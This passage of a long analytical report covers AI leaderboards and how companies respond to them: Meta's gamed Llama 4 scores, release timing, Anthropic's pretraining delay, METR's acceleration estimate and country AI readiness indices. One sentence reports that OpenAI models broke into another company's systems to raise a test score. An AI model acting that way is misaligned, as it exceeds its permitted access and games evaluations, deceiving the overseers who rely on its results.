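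Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Losing first place seems to have driven few customers away from OpenAI in the short run. That fits the figures from OpenRouter, where many customers choose models that rank well below Arena's leader.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's trouble began with gaming in April 2025, when it advertised the Arena score of a Llama 4 variant it had not released. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later suggested that the problem went beyond Arena. As he was leaving the company, he told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

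A company that reports the best variant's score on each test can advertise a set of scores that no single variant achieves. Suppose one variant scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. The company can advertise 80 on both tests, although a customer using either variant would get an average of 70.

LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company and had long doubted that language models were the right approach, so he was not a neutral witness. But he was one of Meta's most senior researchers, and his account matches what Arena's users had discovered. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when others could not reproduce Meta's results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

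LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta postponed Behemoth, a larger Llama 4 model it announced in April. Meta also paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which also recruited researchers from OpenAI. LeCun briefly reported to Wang.

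Meta was already spending heavily before the Llama 4 leaderboard scandal, which weakens the case that the scandal cost it $14 billion. In January 2025, more than two months before Llama 4 came out, Meta told investors that it would spend $60–65 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. At the end of April it raised the range to $64–72 billion, partly because hardware had become more expensive. The midpoint rose by about 9%, so even if Llama 4's reception had caused the whole increase, more than nine tenths of the planned spending would have had another cause.

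The Scale AI deal is a better candidate, because it came two months after the launch and brought in new leadership. But Meta's main problem was a weak model. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* describes Zuckerberg as frustrated by Llama's disappointing progress as well as by the accusations of gaming. Developers who tried the released model could see that it was disappointing, and Zuckerberg would have heard this from them. The scandal may have determined which managers he stopped trusting, and how quickly.

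Arena's response to the episode was useful because it made it harder for Meta's managers to use a good score to hide that a model was poor, and the company replaced them. This does not show whether the replacement was worth the money.

The deal also created a conflict of interest. Scale AI publishes SWE-Bench Pro, so Meta now owns nearly half of a company that ranks Meta's models against those of its rivals.

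### Measuring release dates and investors' reactions

A few eventful months cannot show how often leaderboards change release dates. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare how quickly developers release models after losing first place with how quickly they do so at other times. OpenAI waited 14 weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The shorter gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI suddenly hurried after Gemini 3, because customers were already testing GPT-5.2.

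The date a model was ready would be more informative than its public release date. The number of days safety testers had with it would also be more informative, especially if they regularly got less time after a rival took the lead.

Investors' reactions are equally difficult to interpret. PPC Land reports that Google's shares soared after Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on benchmarks. But investors also learned at the same time, among other things, that Google had put the model into a search engine with billions of users, so the rise could have had little to do with the benchmarks.

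Pope separated the effect of a hospital's rank from the effect of its quality by comparing hospitals with nearly the same score. A study of AI companies could look for days when an unchanged model's rank moved, for instance because Arena corrected an error or changed its formula. Arena's decision to list the released Llama 4 model in 32nd place was almost an ideal case, but it came in April 2025, when new American tariffs were causing large swings in share prices, so its effect on Meta's share price would be hard to isolate.

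Private funding is even harder to study, because investors negotiate for months and rarely explain what persuaded them. An experiment like the one Doshi and colleagues ran might help. Researchers could give professional investors the same revenue and user figures for an unnamed AI company, vary only its leaderboard rank, and ask whether they would invest. If rank changed their answers, developers seeking money would have good reason to care about rank.

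### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 does not fit the patent race models, in which rivals hurry most when they are level. Its Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score by November 17.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Amodei wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). No security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that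 Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. All of this came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, when a company might especially want to appear fast.

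Anthropic may have given up little, since it kept selling its current models and continued research on a smaller scale. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company also had a selfish reason for some of the work, because better security protects its most valuable property from thieves and competitors.

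Caution can attract staff as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and this kind of competition could slow a company down. But he admits that it works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

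Critics think this admission weakens Anthropic's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not justify speeding up AI development.

The delay also does not show that Anthropic ignored its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging how much Anthropic would give up by waiting, and without rivals he might have chosen a longer delay. But he could have known how close they were without a public leaderboard. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom.

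OpenAI also paused training in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems to raise their score on a test. Altman said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the headline is that everyone would be better off slowing down, but each company fears doing so alone. Two leading developers nevertheless slowed part of their work within a few months of each other, and only OpenAI did so after an incident.

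### Speed that comes from better tools

A developer can also release better models faster because its research has become easier. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

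The figures are uncertain and depend largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

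The 80% figure has drawn criticism too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the compute it uses to train the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

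Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same compute, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also buys four times as much research compute, progress would be four times as fast, and more than half of the gain would depend on the extra compute. Tadepalli uses this kind of reasoning to estimate that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's speed-up. Spending would explain part of the rest. That spending could be a response to rivals, although better AI would also have made it worthwhile.

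On the other hand, AI's effect on researchers may be very large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast for progress to double, because progress also depends on compute and the easiest improvements run out. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If the estimate is roughly right, the extra 25% that the French students decoded when they could see their rank looks small compared with a tenfold speedup.

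Studies of release dates from 2026 will need to account for AI tools that speed up research. If developers start releasing models every two months instead of every four, they may be racing, or their researchers may be getting more done. A study could compare companies that lost first place on a leaderboard with companies that did not in the same months, as long as AI was helping both groups to a similar extent.

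Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, but it publishes its benchmark scores freely. Unlike research methods, scores attract customers, but the difference also suggests that Anthropic expects its research methods to help rivals speed up more than its scores would.

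## What country AI indices measure and how far they agree

Indices that rank countries on AI often disagree. In editions from 2023 and 2024, India came 4th in one index and 65th in another. Some indices mainly measure the size of a country's AI industry, while others measure its internet access, institutions or respect for rights. A country's rank also depends on how the producer weights the indicators, and a single policy document can move it several places.

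### Four leading indices

| Index | Producer | Countries | Indicators | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 195 | 69 | 2025 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 36 | 42 | 2024 |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 83 | 122 | 2024 |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 174 | 29 | 2023 |

Oxford Insights is a British consultancy that advises governments on technology. Until 2024 its index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition aims more broadly to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public.

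Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures AI activity, such as research papers, patents, investment and new laws. A panel of experts chose the default weights, but users can change them to produce their own ranking (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). The 2025 version added data for 2024 and simplified the set of indicators (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026 (*AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

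Tortoise Media, a British news company, started the Global AI Index, which covers research, commercial development, talent, infrastructure and the environment companies operate in. The IMF's index combines measures of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation.

More organizations keep launching AI indices, including the OECD in February 2026 (OECD, 2026). Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption from newer ones that measure how responsibly countries govern AI.

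### What a strategy document can be worth

A hypothetical composite index gives 40% of the weight to infrastructure, 40% to skills and 20% to whether the government has published an AI strategy. A country scores 100 on the strategy indicator if it has published one and 0 if it has not.

| Country | Infrastructure | Skills | Strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 0 | 52 |
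| C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

If D publishes a strategy, its total rises from 36 to 56. It passes B and C, although both have better infrastructure and more skilled workers. To gain the same 20 points from infrastructure, D would have to raise that score from 45 to 95, which could take decades. If B and C then publish strategies too, they rise to 72 and 68, and D is last again.

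The document adds so much to a country's score because the indicator is all or nothing. Infrastructure has twice the weight, but the four countries' infrastructure scores span only 35 points, which becomes 14 points in the total.

### The weights in the 2025 readiness index

The 2025 readiness index has six pillars, and Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) give every country's score on each in the corrected edition. Judging by these scores and countries' published totals, AI infrastructure and the development and diffusion of AI appear to count for 25% each, governance and public sector adoption for 15% each, and policy capacity and resilience for 10% each. These weights give Kazakhstan 56.70 points, the same total as in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*. They also reproduce the published order of the countries ranked 58th to 75th.

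A strategy counts towards policy capacity, along with funding and international cooperation. A government that went from zero to full marks on this pillar would gain 10 points, half of what country D gained from its strategy document alone. Those points can still offset a large gap in infrastructure, as Slovakia (73rd) and Rwanda (74th) illustrate.

| Pillar | Weight | Slovakia | Rwanda | Effect on Slovakia's lead |
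|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 55.80 | 33.92 | +5.47 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 31.39 | 29.36 | +0.51 |
| Governance | 15% | 72.50 | 78.75 | −0.94 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 62.12 | 53.62 | +1.28 |
| Policy capacity | 10% | 19.00 | 73.00 | −5.40 |
| Resilience | 10% | 46.62 | 55.62 | −0.90 |

Rwanda's lead in policy capacity almost exactly offsets Slovakia's lead in infrastructure, so their totals differ by less than 0.02 points. With Slovakia's policy score, Rwanda would fall 11 places to 85th, behind Mexico, Kuwait and Albania, which all score above 50 on infrastructure. With full marks for policy, Slovakia would rise 14 places to 59th. If a new strategy earned Slovakia half of its missing policy marks, it would rise five places.

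This is not necessarily a mistake in the index, since a government with a good, well-funded plan may be better placed to benefit from AI than its present infrastructure suggests. But policy is much cheaper and quicker to change than infrastructure, so a government that wants to climb the ranking has reason to start with policy.

The advantage shrinks as more countries publish strategies. WITSA, an international technology industry body, ranks 128 economies in a separate index that is also called the Global AI Index (WITSA, 2026). WITSA found that economies were becoming more alike in the things governments can buy or legislate, such as computing power, data rules and national strategies. They still differed in how well they formed companies that turn research into products, which governments cannot simply mandate.

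### A correction and a change of method

In January 2026 Oxford Insights replaced the scores and ranks it had published a month earlier, because some were wrong. The correction moved the Philippines from 49th, which was already up seven places from the year before (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*), to 43rd. China's total seems to have risen slightly, from 75.55 to about 76.3, but the country fell from 6th to 8th because others gained more.

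China ranked 23rd in the 2024 edition. Its rise of 15 places may partly reflect real progress, but Oxford Insights also changed the index's central question, indicators and weights. As with Doing Business, a country's rank can change because of a change in method alone.

Iida and colleagues think China should rank higher still, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. China scored only 49 for public sector adoption. A score of 56 would have put it 4th, because the countries ranked 4th to 8th are less than one point apart overall.

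### Levy Yeyati's comparison

In the fullest comparison of the indices, *Are we ready for AI?*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2025) correlated countries' scores on the four leading indices and on the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. The average correlation between two indices was 0.47.

This does not mean that the indices agree 47% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution and r is the correlation, the chance that two indices put a random pair of countries in the same order is

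1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Two unrelated indices would agree on the order of half of all country pairs by chance. Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, so the percentages below are only a rough guide.

| Indices compared | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.47 | 66% |
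| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |

Levy Yeyati then added two indices of AI governance, the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The first covers 40 countries with 43 indicators (*AGILE Index 2025*, 2025), and the second measures how well countries protect human rights when they use AI. The average fell to 33%, so the 11 new pairs must have averaged about 20%. Countries that scored higher on the responsible AI index tended to score lower on Stanford's, with a correlation of −0.44. A peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), repeats the range of 33% to 47%.

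Individual countries' ranks varied widely.

| Index | China | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Stanford | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Oxford Insights | 23 | 45 | 21 |
| OECD Going Digital | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| IMF | 29 | 65 | 5 |
| AGILE | 1 | 34 | not covered |
| Responsible AI | 32 | 25 | 6 |

The gap between best and worst rank was 61 places for India, 31 for China and 30 for Estonia, but only 4 for the United States. These gaps are a crude measure of disagreement because the lists differ in length. India ranked 34th of 40 countries in the AGILE Index, near the bottom, but 65th in the IMF's much longer list, well within the top half.

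### Why some indices agree

Stanford and Tortoise may agree closely because both give a lot of weight to the output of a country's researchers and companies, which favours large countries. The IMF and Oxford Insights may agree closely because both give more weight to infrastructure and institutions, which favours rich ones. India has a huge AI workforce and a low average income, so it does well on the first kind of measure and badly on the second. Estonia, which is small and has excellent digital public services, does the reverse.

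Consistent with this, Levy Yeyati also found that average income and being in Latin America or the Caribbean together accounted for 43% of the variation in IMF scores and 39% in Oxford Insights' scores, but only 18% in Tortoise's and 3% in Stanford's.

Comparing only the IMF and Oxford Insights indices would therefore suggest that AI indices agree very well, while comparing only Tortoise and Going Digital would suggest that they have nothing in common. Without the two close pairs, the average for the original five indices drops from 0.47 to about 0.36.

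Low agreement is a fault only if the indices are meant to measure the same thing. On research and innovation, the average correlation was 0.58, and Stanford's scores had almost no relationship with the IMF's (0.02). But the IMF's measure also includes economic integration, so the two were not measuring quite the same thing. The average correlation, calculated from Levy Yeyati's tables, was about 0.64 for measures of infrastructure and 0.36 for measures of governance.

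Levy Yeyati warns that differences in coverage and timing may lower the correlations. Each correlation uses only the countries that both indices cover, and the editions date from 2023 to 2025. Correlations also tend to be lower within a narrow group of countries than across a list that runs from the richest to the poorest, so Stanford's index, with 36 countries, is likely to show lower ones.

Extreme scores, by contrast, can raise a correlation. The United States scored 100 on Tortoise's index and China 54, while Britain, in 4th place, scored 30. The United States and China also lead Stanford's ranking, which would keep the correlation high even if the two indices ordered the remaining countries quite differently. The size of any one correlation is therefore uncertain, but India's and Estonia's very different ranks are hard to explain by timing alone.

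### Old data and old advice

In *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023), the political scientist Erkkilä argues that AI rankings have become too alike. Erkkilä mapped the data sources of seven indices. Three measured AI readiness: Tortoise's index, Oxford Insights' index and a ranking of cities. The other four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital. The new AI rankings took most of their data from existing measures and closely resembled the older indices in makeup.

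New index producers have good reason to reuse existing data. Collecting fresh data on more than 100 countries is expensive, and a ranking that looked nothing like the established ones might seem unreliable. But the existing data reflect older ideas about what governments should do. If an AI index includes a competitiveness score that falls when regulation is strict, a government that wants to rise in the index has a reason to loosen regulation, whether or not that would help it manage AI.

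Erkkilä calls such built-in advice a "policy script", a diagnosis of a problem followed by prescriptions. The index producers described AI as a revolution but gave much the same advice as before, including openness, competitiveness and attracting talented workers. Erkkilä thinks these recommendations push aside alternatives such as regulation and AI ethics.

Indices that share data and assumptions can still rank countries differently if they weight the data differently, so this finding need not conflict with Levy Yeyati's low correlations. Levy Yeyati also included the two governance indices, which cover the alternatives that Erkkilä found missing much more fully. Oxford Insights' 2025 index has pillars for governance and resilience too, so Erkkilä's criticism applies less strongly to the newest indices.

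The World Competitiveness Center at IMD, a Swiss business school, publishes the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) in place of its digital competitiveness ranking. When indices share data, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are accurate. If two producers take their figures on internet access from the same source, their rankings will agree even if the figures are wrong.

Erkkilä studied what the indices contain, not how governments respond to them. Governments could be influenced by the advice, or ministers could quote their country's rank and ignore the rest of the index.

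### Weak indicators and later repairs

Chatham House, a British think tank, criticised the indicators. It described a version of Oxford Insights' index with ten equally weighted indicators, seven of them taken directly from other indices. Having an AI strategy counted as much as the share of people who used the internet.

Oxford Insights has since addressed much of this criticism. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) had 39 indicators in three pillars. UCLA's *Data Critique* reports that the 2024 edition still weighted its indicators, dimensions and pillars equally and drew on many existing indices. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators and weights them unequally. Its whole policy pillar now counts for about as much as the strategy indicator alone did in the version Chatham House described.

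Several of Chatham House's other objections are harder to meet by adding indicators:

- A total for public spending on AI does not reveal whether a government spent the money well.
- A count of AI organisations may treat a leading research university and a tiny start-up as equals.
- Tortoise and Stanford used data on skills that LinkedIn users had reported about themselves, and some users exaggerate.
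- Stanford's figures on companies' use of AI came from a McKinsey survey whose raw data and detailed method were not public.
- Counts of journal citations can understate research from poorer countries.

Stanford has partly addressed the problem by publishing all the data in its Vibrancy Tool and letting users change the weights. A reader who thinks the tool gives too much weight to research can see how the ranking changes when research is excluded. This does not make self-reported data more accurate, and most people will probably see only the default ranking.

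Levy Yeyati adds that the indices can miss work that governments describe only in Spanish or Portuguese. Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for its next edition, which could fill some of these gaps but could also favour governments with enough staff to prepare a good submission.

Oxford Insights also has the same conflict of interest as the World Bank, because it advises governments as well as ranking them.

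### Choosing which rank to quote

When indices disagree, each one should have less influence, as seems to have happened with competing business school rankings. A minister whose country drops in Oxford Insights' index can point to a better result in another index, and an investor who sees both may not trust either very much.

Because the indices disagree, a flattering rank is easier to find. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reported that India came third in Stanford's 2025 release. Oxford Insights ranked India 27th that year. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated a rise to 40th in Oxford Insights' index, although the method had changed since the previous edition. A later correction put Ukraine 41st.

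A country can also rank high more easily when few countries are compared. A 2026 survey of 3,335 public servants, sponsored by Google, compared how ten countries' governments used AI. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026) and iAfrica (2026), which reported South Africa's fourth place, both described these as global ranks. Among the same ten countries, Oxford Insights' scores for public sector adoption put Saudi Arabia fifth and South Africa last. The two results could both be accurate, because the survey covered factors such as public servants' enthusiasm for AI and their access to tools, while Oxford Insights looked at digital policy and online services.

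Levy Yeyati proposes an index with no overall ranking. Every country would report on basics such as infrastructure and skills, then choose further modules that match its own priorities, such as innovation or protecting workers. This would stop countries from competing for rank, much as the World Bank tried to do with B-READY. But a government could still make itself look better by choosing modules in which it already did well.

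Large countries with low incomes can quote indices that measure total activity, and small rich countries can quote those that measure infrastructure and institutions. Other governments have few favorable indices to quote. Latin America and the Caribbean scored below the average for the rest of the world on all six indices for which Levy Yeyati gives regional figures, so a small country there may rank poorly on every index.

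## Governments that made an index rank a target

Uzbekistan's government aims to reach the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. The country came 62nd in the 2025 edition, 25 places higher than two years earlier, and officials link the rise to their work with Oxford Insights, the consultancy that produces the index. Viet Nam, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine have also announced target ranks in AI. Levy Yeyati says governments "invest for the index". There is fairly good evidence that some governments publish documents with rankings in mind, but much less that they redirect spending because of a ranking.

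### Uzbekistan's path to the top 50

President Shavkat Mirziyoyev set the target on October 14, 2024, in the resolution *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The rank is one of eleven indicators with targets for 2026, 2028 and 2030. In August 2026, the president's office gave newer figures for some of these indicators in *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026).

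| Indicator | Start | 2026 target | 2030 target | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the index | 87th | 75th | 50th | 62nd |
| AI laboratories | None | 6 | 10 | More than 20 |
| AI companies in the IT Park, a technology hub | 10 | 20 | 50 | 300 expected by the end of the year |
| AI projects | None | 57 | 185 | More than 100 planned for the year |

The resolution made Sherzod Shermatov, the minister of digital technologies, personally accountable for carrying it out and gave his ministry a five-year, interest-free loan of $50 million. One task in the action plan was to improve Uzbekistan's position in international AI rankings. Two state research bodies had until May 2025 to bring in international experts to analyse the problem, and until September to send proposals to the cabinet.

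Uzbekistan rose from 87th in 2023 to 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). It beat its 2026 target in the 2024 edition, the first after the resolution, and its 2028 target of 65th in the 2025 edition.

The resolution itself probably raised Uzbekistan's score. In the 2023 edition, Oxford Insights noted that Uzbekistan had stated an intention to write a national AI strategy. The only indicator for "vision" was a yes-or-no measure of whether a country had such a strategy. Vision was one of four parts of the government pillar, itself one of three pillars. With equal weights, a published strategy was worth up to 100 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8.3 points out of 100. Tashkent Times reports that the 2024 edition named Uzbekistan among the countries that had formalised their plans for AI that year.

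The president therefore helped meet the target by signing the strategy that contained it. Other indicators changed too, so the ranks alone don't show how many of the 17 places gained in 2024 came from the strategy. The new loan cannot explain the gain, because it began in January 2025.

Oxford Insights gave documents less weight in its 2025 method, but Uzbekistan's strongest result was still for its policy documents. In the corrected scores that Iida and colleagues published, it had 80.50 for policy capacity, tied with Nigeria for 35th place, and 47.05 for AI infrastructure, in 80th place. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* gives the infrastructure score as first published, 45.87.

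The policy score helped Uzbekistan's overall rank but was not the main reason for it. Under the weights that reproduce the published totals, the country would have ranked 77th with no marks for policy and 57th with full marks. It has little left to gain from policy documents. Even with full marks, it would have needed about five more points for infrastructure, or an equivalent gain elsewhere, to reach 50th place, assuming other countries' scores stayed the same.

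### Advice from the index's producer

In April 2026 the Uzbek government announced that the country had risen 25 places in a global AI readiness ranking "following cooperation with Oxford Insights". According to the announcement, *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (gov.uz, 2026), the cooperation began in 2024. It included documents on the use of AI in public services, ethics, procurement and data exchange, as well as a "GovTech Hub". It also included an assessment of Uzbekistan's AI potential and recommendations for using AI in government.

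Rakhmonova reports in *AI capacity has increased* that Shermatov, the minister responsible for Uzbekistan's rank, discussed these results with Richard Stirling, the chief executive of Oxford Insights, which calculates the rank. They also talked about involving a local Oxford Insights office in future work. Neither account mentions a fee, so it is unclear whether Uzbekistan paid one.

Oxford Insights is open about advising governments. In the 2025 index report, Stirling wrote that it had been "a privilege" to support many of them. The same report praises Uzbekistan's "solid and important progress" without mentioning the cooperation. It does not list the governments the company advises or explain how the company keeps that work separate from scoring, though the company may have internal rules about this.

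None of this proves that Oxford Insights favoured Uzbekistan in its scoring. Many of the governance and digital indicators in the 2023 edition came from outside bodies, including the United Nations and the World Bank. The company's researchers decided whether a country had a national strategy, but anyone can check that, and Uzbekistan had published one. Large rises are also fairly common. Kazakhstan's ministry reported a 16-place rise in a single year, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*.

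Uzbekistan ranks lower in the International Monetary Fund's index than in Oxford Insights', although the two indices usually agree closely. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024) reports that the IMF placed Uzbekistan 123rd of 174 countries, level with Tajikistan. Oxford Insights already ranked Uzbekistan 87th in 2023, before the cooperation began, so the advice cannot explain most of the gap. The indices also measure different things. Tajikistan was the first country in Central Asia to adopt a national AI strategy, in 2022, but still shared last place among the Central Asian countries the IMF ranked.

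A more likely problem is that even honest help could give the countries that receive it an advantage, as with the World Bank's advice on Doing Business. Oxford Insights' researchers may also have to judge documents that their colleagues helped write.

Outsiders could look for such an advantage if Oxford Insights published a list of the governments it has advised, with dates. They could then compare those governments with others that had similar ranks and published similar documents in the same year. If the advised governments rose more than the others, outsiders could check whether the extra points came from outside data or from the company's own judgements.

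### Viet Nam, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine

When Viet Nam rose 14 places in an earlier edition of the index, Ly Hoang Tung of the country's science ministry credited the government for simply issuing a national AI strategy, VnExpress reports. He was probably right about the cause. Viet Nam scored 51.82, above the world average of 47.72 for the first time. If the strategy was worth 8.3 points, as it could be in the 2023 edition, Viet Nam would have scored about 43.5 without it.

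In 2026 the science ministry published a draft of a new strategy that aimed for the top 30 of the index and the top three in South-East Asia by 2030, according to Việt Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030*. The draft also called for the number of research papers to grow by 10% a year and patent filings by 16–18%. Some other AI indices count both papers and patents.

The government approved the final strategy on August 28. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam targets ASEAN AI hub status by 2030* (2026) says the country aims to be among the top three in South-East Asia for AI research and development, but does not mention a place in the index. The article covers only some of the strategy's 32 targets, so the strategy may still include the top-30 aim. If the government dropped it, officials may have decided that other targets, such as investing 1–1.5% of GDP in AI each year,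 were more useful.

Saudi Arabia's target is less precise. Levy Yeyati quotes a national strategy that aims for the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and the top ten in an open data index. The AI target, as quoted, does not name an index, so the government could choose whichever one suits it. It can already claim success with Oxford Insights' index, which ranked it 15th in 2025.

Ukraine's ambition is even larger. According to Iida and colleagues, it launched a national strategy in November 2025 to join the world's top three by 2030. Ukraine ranked 41st in their index, about 17 points behind third-placed Britain.

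The table gives each country's rank in the 2025 index and the rank it would have had with full marks for policy capacity, if nothing else had changed.

| Country | Aim | Rank | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure | Rank with full policy marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | Top 50 in this index | 62nd | 80.50 | 47.05 | 57th |
| Viet Nam | Top 30 in this index (draft) | 45th | 53.50 | 57.41 | 32nd |
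| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 in AI | 15th | 92.00 | 62.93 | 14th |
| Ukraine | Top 3 in AI | 41st | 73.50 | 52.40 | 34th |

Viet Nam had the most to gain from policy and could have come close to the draft's target without any new data centres. Full marks on policy would take more than documents, but the strategy approved in August could lift Viet Nam several places in the next edition, before the government has carried out much of it. Comparing its scores on each pillar in the two editions would show how much of any rise came from policy. Ukraine cannot reach the top three through policy alone, and its aim reads more like a slogan than a plan for climbing this index.

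### Do countries "invest for the index"?

Levy Yeyati argues that governments start to spend money on what raises their index scores instead of what their citizens need. For example, he says the United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI institutions and hired foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. He says several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible in indices such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no money to carry them out. He calls the Latin American evidence "anecdotal" and does not compare budgets before and after the indices appeared.

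One of Levy Yeyati's examples is weak. He suggests that high scores in the IMF's index and the AGILE Index of AI governance reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI. But the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before either index existed, so the scores cannot have prompted the law, though they may have pleased officials later. He also describes work on ethics and rights in Brazil and Chile that brought them little credit in the rankings, so at least some governments fund work that many indices barely count.

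Uzbekistan offers a better test because its government has published targets, dates and some spending figures. The government approved its strategy in October 2024, and the country had risen 25 places by December 2025. The government launched a supercomputer built on technology from the American company NVIDIA in July 2026, too late to have contributed to the rise.

Still, real spending followed, and by August 2026 the government had put $24 million of computing equipment into operation and was considering a proposal to spend another $70 million. The new computer was running at 90% of capacity within a month of its launch, according to the President of Uzbekistan. A machine bought only for show would probably be idle more often, though heavy use does not prove that the projects are worthwhile.

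Computing power earns points in the index and is also useful, so the purchase does not reveal the government's motive. Spending on things the index barely measures is better evidence of motive. The 2024 resolution ordered ministries to collect 25 kinds of data, including groundwater readings, images of cracked buildings and scans for diagnosing liver cancer. A government interested only in its rank would have little reason to collect these. According to the resolution, the strategy also originated in a meeting between the president and entrepreneurs, not in the index.

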